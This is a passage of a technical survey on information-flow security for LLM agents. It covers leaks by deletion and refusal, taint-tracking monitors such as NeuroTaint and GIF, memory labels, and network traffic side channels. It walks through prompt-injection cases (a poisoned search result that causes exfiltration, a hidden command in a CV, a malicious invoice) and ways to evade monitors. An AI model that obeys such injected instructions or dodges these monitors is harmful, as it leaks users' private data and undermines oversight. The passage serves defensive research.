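This test counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion. An agent that silently deleted the false entries would have scored as perfectly secure. In the run Shim and colleagues describe in detail, Emily's page contained an instruction to copy the exact wording of the diagnoses, and the agent drafted "verified entries" containing all three. PrivacyChecker approved the draft because Emily's page described the exchange as coordination of medical treatment. FlowSeal blocked it because Mark hadn't consented. The drop from 34.7 percent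 to zero is good evidence that a mandatory check controls explicit flows better than an advisory one, but it provides no evidence about disclosure by omission.

### Deletions that contain no text

The interceptor's algorithm sorts tool calls into reads, writes and shares, and requests to FlowSeal itself. It runs any other call without checking it. A deletion therefore reaches the judge only if the developer has listed the delete tool as a write.

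Even then, the call may not contain any text for the judge to check. If the agent tidies Emily's page by submitting a new version, the call contains the remaining entries, and the judge can match them against Mark's records. But Notion's *Delete a block* describes a call that identifies a paragraph or list item by its ID and includes none of its text, so the judge would have only a string of random characters to compare with the three diagnoses.

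The interceptor could look up the text first, but it would then show the judge a false statement, such as "Mark has asthma", which matches nothing in the records. The judge's instructions tell it to block a denial, but it would need to be told that the agent is deleting the statement, and it would have to classify the deletion as a denial. The agent makes no call about the true entries, so there is nothing to intercept. They leak the way x leaks in Denning and Denning's program when the assignment doesn't run.

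It might be better to ask a judge which data a tool call depends on. In RTBAS, Zhong and colleagues use a language model to estimate this, and the system asks the user when it can't ensure that the call is safe. A deletion on Emily's page clearly depends on Mark's records, although its text doesn't derive from them. A context label would block the deletion without a judge, if the delete tool counts as a sink. Blocking it is right here, because any agent that completes the clean-up correctly has answered Emily's questions.

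### A pattern spread over several calls

The judge receives the protected records and one proposed output, but not what the agent has already sent. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split a fact across several writes that each seem harmless. They suspect that something similar explains why Channel Decoupling leaks a little more than the Workspace Lure under FlowSeal.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same weakness in ordinary programs. Suppose a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, four purchases reveal all 16. Each release follows the policy, which limits how many digits the shop releases but not who chooses them. Emily has the same control over the clean-up because she writes the entries.

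One fix is to show the judge everything already sent to the same recipient. Another is to hold back all edits until the agent has finished, as FLOWSH does with file changes, and have the judge compare the page before and after. With either fix, the judge might spot the pattern on Emily's page, but inputs would be longer and edits slower.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. After a block, FlowSeal's agent rewrites its text and tries again. If the judge had a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving each rewrite, independently of the others, the chance of at least one of ten getting through would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18 percent. The judge isn't fully consistent. In one published run, it marked a vague rewrite SAFE when the agent submitted it for checking, but the interceptor, which uses the same judge, blocked the rewrite when the agent tried to post it.

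### What a block reveals

FlowSeal's judge gives no reasons because an explanation could leak information. But Emily can still see whether the text appears, which depends on what is in Mark's records.

An example from database research shows how much a refusal can reveal. *Query Auditing*, by Shmatikov, credits it to Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses any question whose answer would determine one of them. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be less than 5, because the numbers add up to 15. If it were more than 5, many combinations would still be possible and the auditor could have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that the largest is exactly 5, which means all three numbers are 5.

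Emily could try this on FlowSeal by sending ten statements about Mark's health and asking the agent to post each one separately on a shared page. A judge that blocks only what matches the records would let the false statements through, so Emily could infer that the ones missing from the page are true. Shim and colleagues didn't test this, and a cautious judge might block all ten, in which case Emily would learn very little.

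*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014) studies auditors whose refusals provably reveal nothing. Such an auditor decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and its earlier answers, so the user could predict each refusal. The version of FlowSeal that always blocks unknown recipients has this property, but it completed no harmless requests. A compromise would be to give the judge the categories of the protected records without their contents. The judge could then block every statement about Mark's health, true or false. Emily would learn that the agent holds a record about his health, and that fact may itself be sensitive, but she would not learn what the record contains.

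### Agents that describe what they removed

Sometimes an agent deletes the right information but reveals it when mentioning the deletion. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to remove a password from a file before sharing it. The assistant removes the password, then adds a comment about the removal that quotes the password in full.

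In tests with six models, after a user had withdrawn an item, about half of the documents mentioned the edit, and a reader who saw only the finished document could recover the item from about 13 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues counted the model's whole reply as the document, including any remarks around the requested text. Most mentions of the edit were in those remarks. When the prompt told the model that the whole reply would go to the recipient, 36.4 percent of documents still mentioned the edit.

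These are explicit flows when the comment names the item, and a filter on the output can catch them. Of 1,239 documents that mentioned an edit, the reader could recover the item from 303. Deleting the sentence that mentioned the edit cut that number to 24, while deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length cut it only to 293.

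## Influence that passes through the model and its memory

When an agent tidies Emily's page, it compares her statements with Mark's records inside the language model, where no monitor can track the comparison. FIDES' context label and ChainCaps' context budget therefore treat everything the model has read as affecting everything it writes, which causes label creep. To limit this, researchers have tried to estimate which inputs actually affect the output.

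### Copying and choosing look the same inside a model

Denning and Denning could separate explicit from implicit flows because a program has assignments and conditionals. A language model has neither and instead writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that it computes from the whole context. An agent does this both when it types "$92,000" into an email and when it types the address of page A because the salary is high. Only the first output contains the salary, but the same kind of computation produces both. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any input token may influence any output token.

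Garby and colleagues observe that guarantees ignoring control flow are weakest where data and control are interchangeable and control flow can leak information efficiently. The agents that spelled out private text by opening one web address per letter are an example.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and proposes two ways to improve on a single label for the whole context. One is to estimate how much information an output carries about each input. The other is to remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change.

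### Removing documents and running the model again

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, removed inputs, in work that predates both FIDES and CaMeL. Their system first lets the model answer using all the documents C. It then considers a more permissive label L′, sets aside every document too restricted for L′, and computes how likely the model would have been to write the same answer y from the remaining documents C′. It accepts L′ if

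U(y given C) − U(y given C′) ≤ λ

where U is higher when the model is more likely to write y, and λ is the loss the designer will tolerate. Finally, the system runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with label L′.

In one example, a web search for the population of New York returns "approximately 8.4 million" from a trusted page and "around 8 million" from an untrusted one. The model would probably still answer 8.4 million without the untrusted page, so the system drops that page and labels the new answer trusted.

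The second run makes the method safer than estimating influence alone, because even if a prompt injection distorts the estimate, the returned text still comes only from documents that the new label permits.

However, the choice of label can leak a secret. Suppose an agent has public instructions to open page B by default, and a payroll file makes it open page A if the salary is above $50,000. If the salary is $48,000, the agent chooses B with or without the file, so the system drops the file and allows the visit. If the salary is $92,000, the agent chooses A, which is unlikely without the file, so the system keeps the strict label and the policy blocks the visit. The operator sees either a visit to B or no visit, and learns whether the salary is above $50,000.

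With Llama 2 models, the method found exactly the right labels for 86 percent of questions on synthetic records, each with 14 documents to choose from. On pairs of news articles, it improved 39 to 57 percent of the labels that could be improved, when the right articles were always among those supplied. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are old. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could include such a method, but they left it out for simplicity.

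### NeuroTaint's counterfactual test

*Ghost in the Agent*, by Yuandao Cai and colleagues, describes NeuroTaint, a tool from April 2026 that examines the log of a finished run. It looks for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sink:

- **Explicit content propagation:** content from the source appears in the sink call, possibly in different words.
- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes whether the agent makes the call, or which tool it calls, without its content appearing there.
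- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the source and the sink are in different sessions or on either side of a stored memory.

The last kind overlaps with the other two, since an agent can either copy a stored note or let it affect a decision.

In the example of implicit influence, an agent searches the web for instructions and normally passes what it finds to a tool that runs code. An attacker plants a search result with an instruction to send all results to an outside address first. The agent then calls `http_exfil` instead of `execute_code` and sends its research to the attacker. The example also contains an explicit flow, because the agent copies the attacker's address from the search result into the call. A taint tracker could follow the address, but showing that the search result caused the change of tool requires a different kind of evidence.

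NeuroTaint first looks for signs of copying, including hidden markers, shared strings and similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint flags an implicit flow. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to check the prediction, and the confidence score also comes from the model.

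NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so an attacker could avoid detection by putting the same malicious instruction on two web pages. If either page is enough to cause the tool call, replacing one leaves the other to cause it, and the test could miss the influence of both.

Comparing a run with a neutral replacement also works less well for confidentiality than for integrity, as the salary agent that opens page B by default illustrates.

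| | Salary $48,000 | Salary $92,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page the agent opens | B | A |
| Page it would open with neutral text | B | B |
| Result of the test | no influence | influence |
| What the operator learns | not above $50,000 | above $50,000 |

The test misses the leak in the first column, which resembles a hidden implicit flow in an ordinary program. A noninterference check would catch it by comparing the two salaries with each other.

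NeuroTaint also runs its test only when the agent calls a sink. If a poisoned page causes an agent not to send a security warning, there is no sink call, so the test does not run.

### What TaintBench compares

To evaluate NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint reached an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline they call FIDES. The table groups their more detailed results.

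| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit flow | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Implicit influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other scenarios without a flow | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely shared a topic with the source. It seldom raised a false alarm elsewhere, but real agents often read and write about the same topic, so its false alarm rate could be much higher in practice.

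The baseline doesn't represent FIDES well. Cai and colleagues describe it as treating a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, and they don't mention a context label. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, perhaps because it didn't recognize their tools, and those four account for 40 of its 92 missed flows. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's score.

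The planner that Costa and colleagues describe would label every tool call untrusted once the poisoned search result entered the context, and the policy for consequential actions would block `http_exfil`. If the planner kept the result in a variable, the attacker's instruction wouldn't reach the model that chooses the tools.

The low score across sessions also reflects the baseline's design. FIDES labels any stored data that a tool changes, so an implementation that saved these labels could still recognize a confidential forecast in a later session.

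With correct, saved labels, a context label would flag all 200 real flows. It would also flag most or all of the 160 scenarios in which a source and a sink both appear without a flow between them. If it flagged all 160 and nothing else, its F1 would be

2 × 200 / (2 × 200 + 160) ≈ 0.71

NeuroTaint raised only 16 false alarms, which could save an investigator a lot of time, but it missed 13 flows that a context label should catch.

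The scores also depend on the model running the agent. NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of flows in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, but only 54.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what its designers intended to happen, so an attack that the model ignores still counts as a missed flow.

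NeuroTaint audits a run in 0.25 seconds on average, but only after the run has finished. It can help an investigator find the page that caused an email, but it can't stop the email from being sent. Also, no theorem bounds what it misses.

### GIF and local sensitivity

Štorek and colleagues estimate the amount of information instead. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), is based on the effect that adding a little random noise U to the embeddings of one passage in the prompt would have. It defines the flow from that passage as the information that the model's next token Y gives about U. The more strongly the passage affects the output, the more the noise would change the distribution of the next token.

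Computing this quantity exactly is impractical for a large model. GIF therefore uses the model's derivatives at the actual prompt to calculate an approximate upper bound:

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1 + τλ<sub>i</sub>) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The variance of the noise is τ, and each λ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the next-token distribution responds to noise in one direction. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof first compares each disturbed distribution with the original one instead of with the average of the disturbed distributions, which can only raise the estimate. It then approximates the difference using the model's derivatives and shows that the remaining error becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. Štorek and colleagues checked the mathematics in Lean.

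An agent that screens job applicants illustrates GIF. Its trusted instructions require five years of experience, but an applicant with two years has hidden a command in their CV telling the agent to recommend hiring them at $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden command, 27 to the trusted instructions and 16 to the rest of the context. These figures depend on the size of the noise, so the 82 bits do not measure how much of the CV someone could reconstruct from the recommendation.

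"Locally sound" means the bound holds in the limit of very small changes around one prompt. Štorek and colleagues say they don't examine how the model behaves under arbitrary changes. But someone trying to infer a salary cares about large changes, such as from $48,000 to $92,000.

A simplified version of the salary agent shows how different the two questions are. Let s be the salary in thousands of dollars, and suppose the agent opens page A with probability

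p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−5(s − 50)</sup>)

and page B otherwise. To keep the example simple, add the noise directly to the salary. At $48,000, p is about 0.00005, and the agent's sensitivity is λ = 5²p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0011. With noise of about $100, τ is 0.01, and the main term of the bound is

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0.01 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.000008 bits

This is a sensible result for GIF, because changing the salary by $100 hardly affects which page the agent opens. But if the salary is equally likely to be $48,000 or $92,000, the page reveals almost exactly one bit about it. A sharp threshold can therefore leak a secret even when local sensitivity is close to zero on both sides of the threshold.

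The theorem also covers only one output token at a time and doesn't bound the error at a particular noise level. Adding noise to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real change in wording. The proof assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt, and checking the mathematics in Lean doesn't establish that a deployed model does.

In practice, Štorek and colleagues use GIF mainly to rank tokens by influence. They tested whether injected or private text ranked higher in runs that violated a policy than in runs that didn't. The table gives the probability, averaged over six models, that a random violating run scores higher than a random harmless one when scored on the 50 most influential tokens. Random guessing would give 0.5. For comparison, they reimplemented RTBAS's method, which relies on the model's attention weights.

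| Benchmark | What it tests | GIF | RTBAS method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosure of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

This test identifies the malicious or private tokens for the scorer, information that a real system would not have. In a more realistic design, GIF selects the most influential passages and another language model decides whether to allow the action. When given up to three passages, that model performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole run. GIF is evidently good at finding the relevant text, but the decision still depends on a model's judgement.

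A small model can also do the ranking for a larger one. Replacing a target model with a Qwen 3 model of 0.6 billion parameters changed the F1 of the final decisions by at most 0.7 points, even when the target had about 200 times as many parameters. With a small model, GIF needs less compute and may work for target models whose internals are secret. But a bound calculated from the small model's derivatives doesn't apply to the larger one.

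The confidentiality results concern data that an agent discloses in its output. In one run, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out the neighbour's address. GIF assigned zero flow to the address, which is reasonable for deciding whether to restrict the comment. It would be risky to treat the zero as proof that the address had no effect on anything the agent did.

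### Memory without labels

An estimate or a label is of little use if it disappears when a session ends. *Ghost in the Agent* describes an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast and puts it in a report three days later. Each session looks harmless on its own, because the first only writes to memory and the second starts by reading from it.

NeuroTaint connects the sessions with a provenance graph, a record of which tool calls supplied data to which others. It stores the source's label alongside the forecast, saves the graph to disk, and restores both in the later session. Reading the forecast doesn't trigger an alert. When the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint checks for copied content and, if it finds none, runs the counterfactual test.

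Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH also keeps labels between sessions, but it gives each file only one label. If an agent keeps all its notes in one file, a single note based on a stranger's email can make the whole file untrusted, and every later command that reads the file inherits that label. Separate files would reduce the problem. Files without a stored label get a default from the configuration, so a permissive default could mark old confidential notes as public.

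### SPA's labelled results

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result separately. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. The instruction could change Tuesday's plan, but the account number could send the payment to the attacker even if the plan is what the user wanted.

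SPA has a language model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. This planner never sees the results of tools or the contents of memory. On Tuesday it sees only a description of the stored invoice, including its format, what it represents and which request produced it. If the plan needs the invoice, a `retrieve` step loads it during execution and restores its label:

label of loaded data = stored label ⊔ pc

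As in LLMbda, pc is the label of the current branch. The account number is still untrusted on Tuesday, so a payment tool that requires trusted data will reject it.

SPA checks the whole plan before it runs, including both branches of every conditional, much as Denning and Denning's compiler did. This works because the planner must use a small language with six kinds of step and no arbitrary calculations. If a plan opened page A or B depending on a confidential salary, SPA would reject it as long as the web tool's policy accepted only public data.

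To test memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, as the planner. Without attacks, the label checks reduced task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, mainly because many tasks use outside data in actions that require trusted data. When a later request needed an earlier result, the later plan retrieved it 73.4 percent of the time overall, and 89.9 percent of the time when the earlier request had saved it.

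Attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of runs with the label checks and 0.3 percent without them. When Girrens and Wang removed the checks and showed stored values to later planners, the rate was still only 0.6 percent. The attacks therefore did little to test memory, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark is a weak test of delayed attacks.

SPA's rules also appear to leave an implicit flow between requests. SPA saves results only after a request finishes successfully, and the planner receives their descriptions without labels. Suppose Monday's plan fails if a salary is above $50,000, perhaps because a tool in that branch returns an error. On Tuesday, the planner can check whether a saved result exists and write a plan that opens a different public page in each case. SPA would treat the choice of page as public because the planner makes it without using the stored value. The leak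 works like the one through CaMeL's retry loop, except that the next attempt comes in a later request.

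## Leaks through timing and network traffic

SPA can keep a label on an invoice from Monday to Tuesday, but the label doesn't affect how long Tuesday's plan takes or how much data crosses the network while it runs. Someone with access to the connection can measure both, even if the data is encrypted.

### What encryption leaves visible

Most agents reach their models and tools over TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), TLS hides the content of a message but barely changes its length:

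size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

where C is a small constant. An observer can also see when each packet travels, in which direction, and the internet address at the other end. Often the site's name is visible too, because the user's device sends it unencrypted while setting up the connection.

A chatbot usually sends its reply as the model writes it, token by token. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that reconstructed plausible replies from those lengths alone.

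An agent's traffic also has a coarser pattern, because the agent alternates between calling a model and running a tool. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Code in *ANT*, a dataset of agent traffic. When Claude Code searches the web, the model's provider runs the search, so most of the traffic goes to the provider. When it fetches a page, the user's machine looks up the site's name and downloads the page. An observer can tell the two steps apart without decrypting the traffic.

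If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the observer sees only the user's connection to the provider, but can still see pauses in the traffic. A request for a picture, for instance, may produce a short stream of text, a pause, and then one large file.

### The network, the tool's operator and other customers

The network observer could be an internet provider, an employer, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi. They can see every connection the agent makes from the user's side, but not the contents.

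The operator of a tool or website can read the requests it receives, but can't see the agent's other connections. If an agent opens a page, reads a payroll file and then opens another page on the same site, the gap between the requests includes the time the agent spent on the file. An operator can also deliberately add delays, as SNOOP's timing probe did with limited success. The traffic studies below all put the observer on the network, so they provide little evidence about what an operator could learn from ordinary gaps.

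Another customer of the same model service doesn't see this traffic but may share a cache with the agent. A service can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second reply begins sooner. McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack by Zheng and colleagues in which someone on the same server sends guesses at other people's prompts and times the replies. Some services also reuse results for prompts with similar meanings, so guesses there don't have to be exact.

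Suppose a prompt consists of a known form followed by a five-digit salary. If the cache matched one digit at a time, an attacker could find each digit in at most ten guesses, or the whole salary in 50, instead of trying up to 100,000 salaries. If the cache matched only longer blocks, the attacker would have to guess the whole salary at once. Each guess may also enter the cache, so the attacker can't simply repeat a noisy measurement.

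Zheng and colleagues aimed this attack at language-model services in general, not at agents. An agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so caching helps it a lot. But if the cache requires an exact match, an attacker would have to reproduce everything before the secret, including the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and earlier messages. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents the attack, but the service can then reuse less work.

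### AgentPrint

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) presents AgentPrint, an attack that analyzes encrypted traffic to infer which agent someone is using. The researchers tested it on 50 popular GPTs for tasks such as drawing diagrams and finding research papers. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users have customized with their own instructions, files and tools. They prepared 150 prompts for each GPT, first asking it for suggestions to make sure the prompts triggered its main functions.

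Automated browsers on three servers in Singapore submitted the prompts while a program recorded the packets. This produced 7,311 recordings of the 50 GPTs and 428 of 166 others. The GPTs' tools ran on OpenAI's side, so a tool call could be detected in the recordings only by its effect on the traffic reaching the browser.

Each recording is a list of packets with a time, a direction and a size. AgentPrint divides it into 1,800 equal time windows and, for each window j and direction d, computes

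N<sub>d</sub>(j) = number of packets, and B<sub>d</sub>(j) = total bytes

That makes 2 × 2 × 1,800 = 7,200 numbers per recording. Both measures are useful because streamed text arrives as many small packets, whereas a picture adds a lot of bytes at once. A convolutional neural network, which is good at finding local patterns, then learns which patterns belong to which GPT.

The table compares AgentPrint's scores with simple guessing. For occupations, the guess is always the three most common categories in the group.

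| What AgentPrint had to identify | Traffic or data used | Score | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of 50 GPTs | Traffic with ChatGPT only | F1 0.82 | about 0.02 |
| Which of 50 GPTs | All the browser's traffic | F1 0.87 | about 0.02 |
| Which of 50 GPTs, or none of them | All the browser's traffic | F1 0.85 | about 0.02 |
| Which of five behaviours | All the browser's traffic | F1 0.89 or 0.92 | about 0.2 |
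| Occupation, three guesses allowed | Simulated users | 73.9% | 51.7% |
| Occupation, three guesses allowed | Survey of 49 people | 69.1% | 67.3% |

The five behaviours are calling an outside service, analyzing a document, making an image, sending the user to another site and replying in plain text. (The main text gives 0.924 for this task and the appendix 0.889.)

The results for identifying GPTs are strong, but the test favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs without special tools, discarded short text-only replies, and assumed that the attacker could separate the conversation from the user's other browsing. However, they recorded live ChatGPT traffic, so the scores already reflect any padding OpenAI was using at the time.

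The evidence on occupations is much weaker. For the simulated users, language models invented a working day for each occupation and picked the GPTs that would help with it. For the 49 real people, Zhang and colleagues didn't capture any traffic. They asked which GPTs these people would use at work, then added errors to the answers at AgentPrint's error rate. With three guesses, the method barely beat always naming managers, technologists and clerks. With one guess, it was right 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for always naming managers, so the choice of GPTs reveals something about a person's job. An observer may not need to infer the job to learn something sensitive, since regular use of a GPT for diagnosing illness is sensitive in itself.

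### Recognizing the task

A general-purpose agent uses the same tools for many jobs, so knowing which agent someone uses reveals less about the job. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals it. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, which gave 60,000 exchanges. They also recorded teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of work, such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analyzing contracts. They report 2,838 team runs in the abstract, but in the detailed account they say they kept 3,970.

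In the direct exchanges, which resemble chatbot use, a classifier saw only the traffic carrying the model's replies. It identified which of six kinds of prompt had produced them 67.4 percent of the time, against 16.7 percent for guessing. For the agent teams, a classifier identified the kind of work with 85 to 86 percent accuracy, against 10 percent for guessing. It had not trained on the specific tasks in the test. (The abstract gives higher figures, 76.7 percent for prompts and up to 90.7 percent for teams.)

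The timing of the traffic was informative even without packet sizes. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on size or volume, accuracy for the teams was still 54 to 59 percent. Accuracy was 67 to 78 percent when they used all features but traffic from only one agent in the team.

Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the classifier was trained on teams whose agents talked to each other directly and tested on teams with a central planner, or the reverse. A real attacker might not know how a team is organized. The recordings were also unusually clean, because all the agents used the same small model and the teams' traffic never left the machine, whereas delays on the internet would blur the timing.

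ANT is a harder test. Li and colleagues ran agents on cloud servers, recorded 3,114 runs and used the agents' logs to match packets to individual steps. They hid the internet addresses from the classifiers, then compared existing traffic-analysis methods on three tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of best method | Trivial rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of five types of work | 72.7% | about 33%, always the most common type |
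| Which of 47 kinds of step | 46.2% | 25%, always "search" |
| Malicious or harmless | 98.1% | 90.4%, always "harmless" |

(The 33 percent assumes that the test runs have the same mix as the whole dataset.)

All 13 methods scored above 90 percent on the last task, but seven missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four methods detected nearly all attacks on websites but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a sandbox. Those runs look like ordinary programming from outside. The classifiers also often confused checking scientific evidence with answering general questions, because both consist mostly of searching and summarizing.

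Li and colleagues want organizations to be able to audit their agents without reading private content. They acknowledge that an outsider could use the same methods to spy on people.

### The names of the sites an agent visits

Site names can reveal more than timing does. If pages A and B were on different websites, an internet provider could learn whether the salary is above the threshold by seeing which site the agent contacted. If both pages were on the same site, the provider would see the same name either way.

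In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's own machine. In one set of tests, the agent visited about 70 domains per question. The researchers gave GPT-4o the list of domains, plus five other lists with the questions that produced them, and asked it to reconstruct the original question. A second model scored 20 reconstructions from 0 to 1.

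| What the observer sees | Same goal | Same subject matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full web addresses | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| All domains | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| All domains, with timing | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 10% of domains | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 2% of domains | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Adding the timing made no consistent difference. There is no score for guessing without any traffic, but the last row suggests it would be well above zero, since 2 percent of 70 domains is only one or two. The observer could usually tell what the user was trying to do, but identified the exact subject less often.

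Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of searches by invented people. Their method scored 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for military veteran status. If these people resemble the US population, most are insured and few are veterans, so guessing without the traffic might score almost as well.

This attack works only if the observer can read the site names. A VPN would hide them from the internet provider, although the VPN's operator could still see them. An IP address alone may not identify the site, because many unrelated services may share it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also describes this problem. When an agent browses from the servers of the company that provides it, the user's internet provider doesn't see those visits.

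### Whisper Leak and rare topics

Whisper Leak is an attack on chatbots, but agents stream text from models in the same way. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, 100 times each. They mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of network packets. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. They put random guessing at 50 percent on this measure.

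A government searching for one topic would face far more irrelevant conversations. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision with 10,000 irrelevant conversations for each relevant one. For the same 17 models, they report that an attacker could find 20 percent of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

That estimate is fragile. When the attacker tries to find half of the relevant conversations, reported precision for four of the models drops from 100 to 10.5 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,343 irrelevant test conversations, a fifth of the total, would produce exactly this figure. At that rate, the attacker would get 10,000 / 2,343 ≈ 4.27 false alarms for each relevant conversation, so

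precision = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

By the same calculation, one false alarm at the 20 percent setting would have cut precision from 100 percent to about 4.5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that these figures are extrapolations. The attack clearly separates the topic from others, but the test is too small to establish that it would work for mass surveillance.

### Why labels can't cover time

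The theorems for ChainCaps, FIDES and LLMbda describe a run as a series of actions and data, with no clock and no packets. If a<sub>i</sub> is an action, t<sub>i</sub> the time at which it becomes visible and s<sub>i</sub> its size on the network, then

the observer in the theorem sees a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>

the observer on the network sees (t<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>), …, (t<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>)

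Proving that an agent takes the same actions in two runs doesn't show that the timing and size of its network traffic also match. Someone watching the network may learn from when the actions happen, even without seeing the actions themselves.

A designer could extend the theorem to cover timing, but the result would be hard to satisfy. If the clock carried a label like any other data, that label would become secret as soon as the agent read a payroll file, and the system would have to block every later action that an outsider could time. The alternative is to make the visible times and sizes follow a pattern that doesn't depend on the secret, as Lampson suggested in 1973.

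### Padding, batching and fixed-rate sending

McDonald and Bar Or measured three partial defences. The scores below are for attacks on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data, amount not measured |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks, delay not measured |
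| Insert dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, although they simulated it on recorded traffic. After they told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attack, both companies added random padding.

These defences hide the lengths of individual words better than they hide an agent's workflow. A little padding can't hide the size of a large image, and neither padding nor sending tokens in batches of five would hide a long wait for a tool. The result Pouryousef and colleagues got without size features also suggests that padding alone isn't enough.

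A research agent can also change which sites it visits. Jeong and colleagues ran a decoy question alongside each real one, which roughly doubled the browsing, and the score for recovering the user's goal fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Cutting the domains the agent visited to 10 percent had the same effect on the score, and a model's rating of the agent's reports hardly changed (8.54 instead of 8.55). Visiting fewer sites therefore looks like the better choice, at least for questions like these.

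The strongest defence is fixed-rate sending, in which the system sends packets of one size at regular intervals and uses dummy packets when it has no real data to send. McDonald and Bar Or say that this takes a lot of bandwidth and time, but give no figure. For example, a connection that sends one kilobyte every 50 milliseconds carries 6 megabytes in five minutes. An agent that needed to send only 600 kilobytes in that time would send ten times as much data as necessary, while a 2-megabyte picture would take 100 seconds. The system also has to hide when the task ends. If it keeps every connection open for exactly one, two, four or eight minutes, the duration reveals at most two bits of information.

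NetShaper, which McDonald and Bar Or describe, is a compromise that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals to satisfy differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a secret can change the probability of what an observer sees. NetShaper's guarantee covers packet sizes and timing, which a theorem about labels does not.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents that would combine labels with control over traffic. They list four ways information could still leak: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether the agent makes a call at all, and which of several acceptable wordings it chooses. To counter these leaks, they propose releasing requests only in fixed time windows, padding outputs to fixed sizes, requiring templates and limiting how much an agent can send. They haven't built or measured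 any of this.

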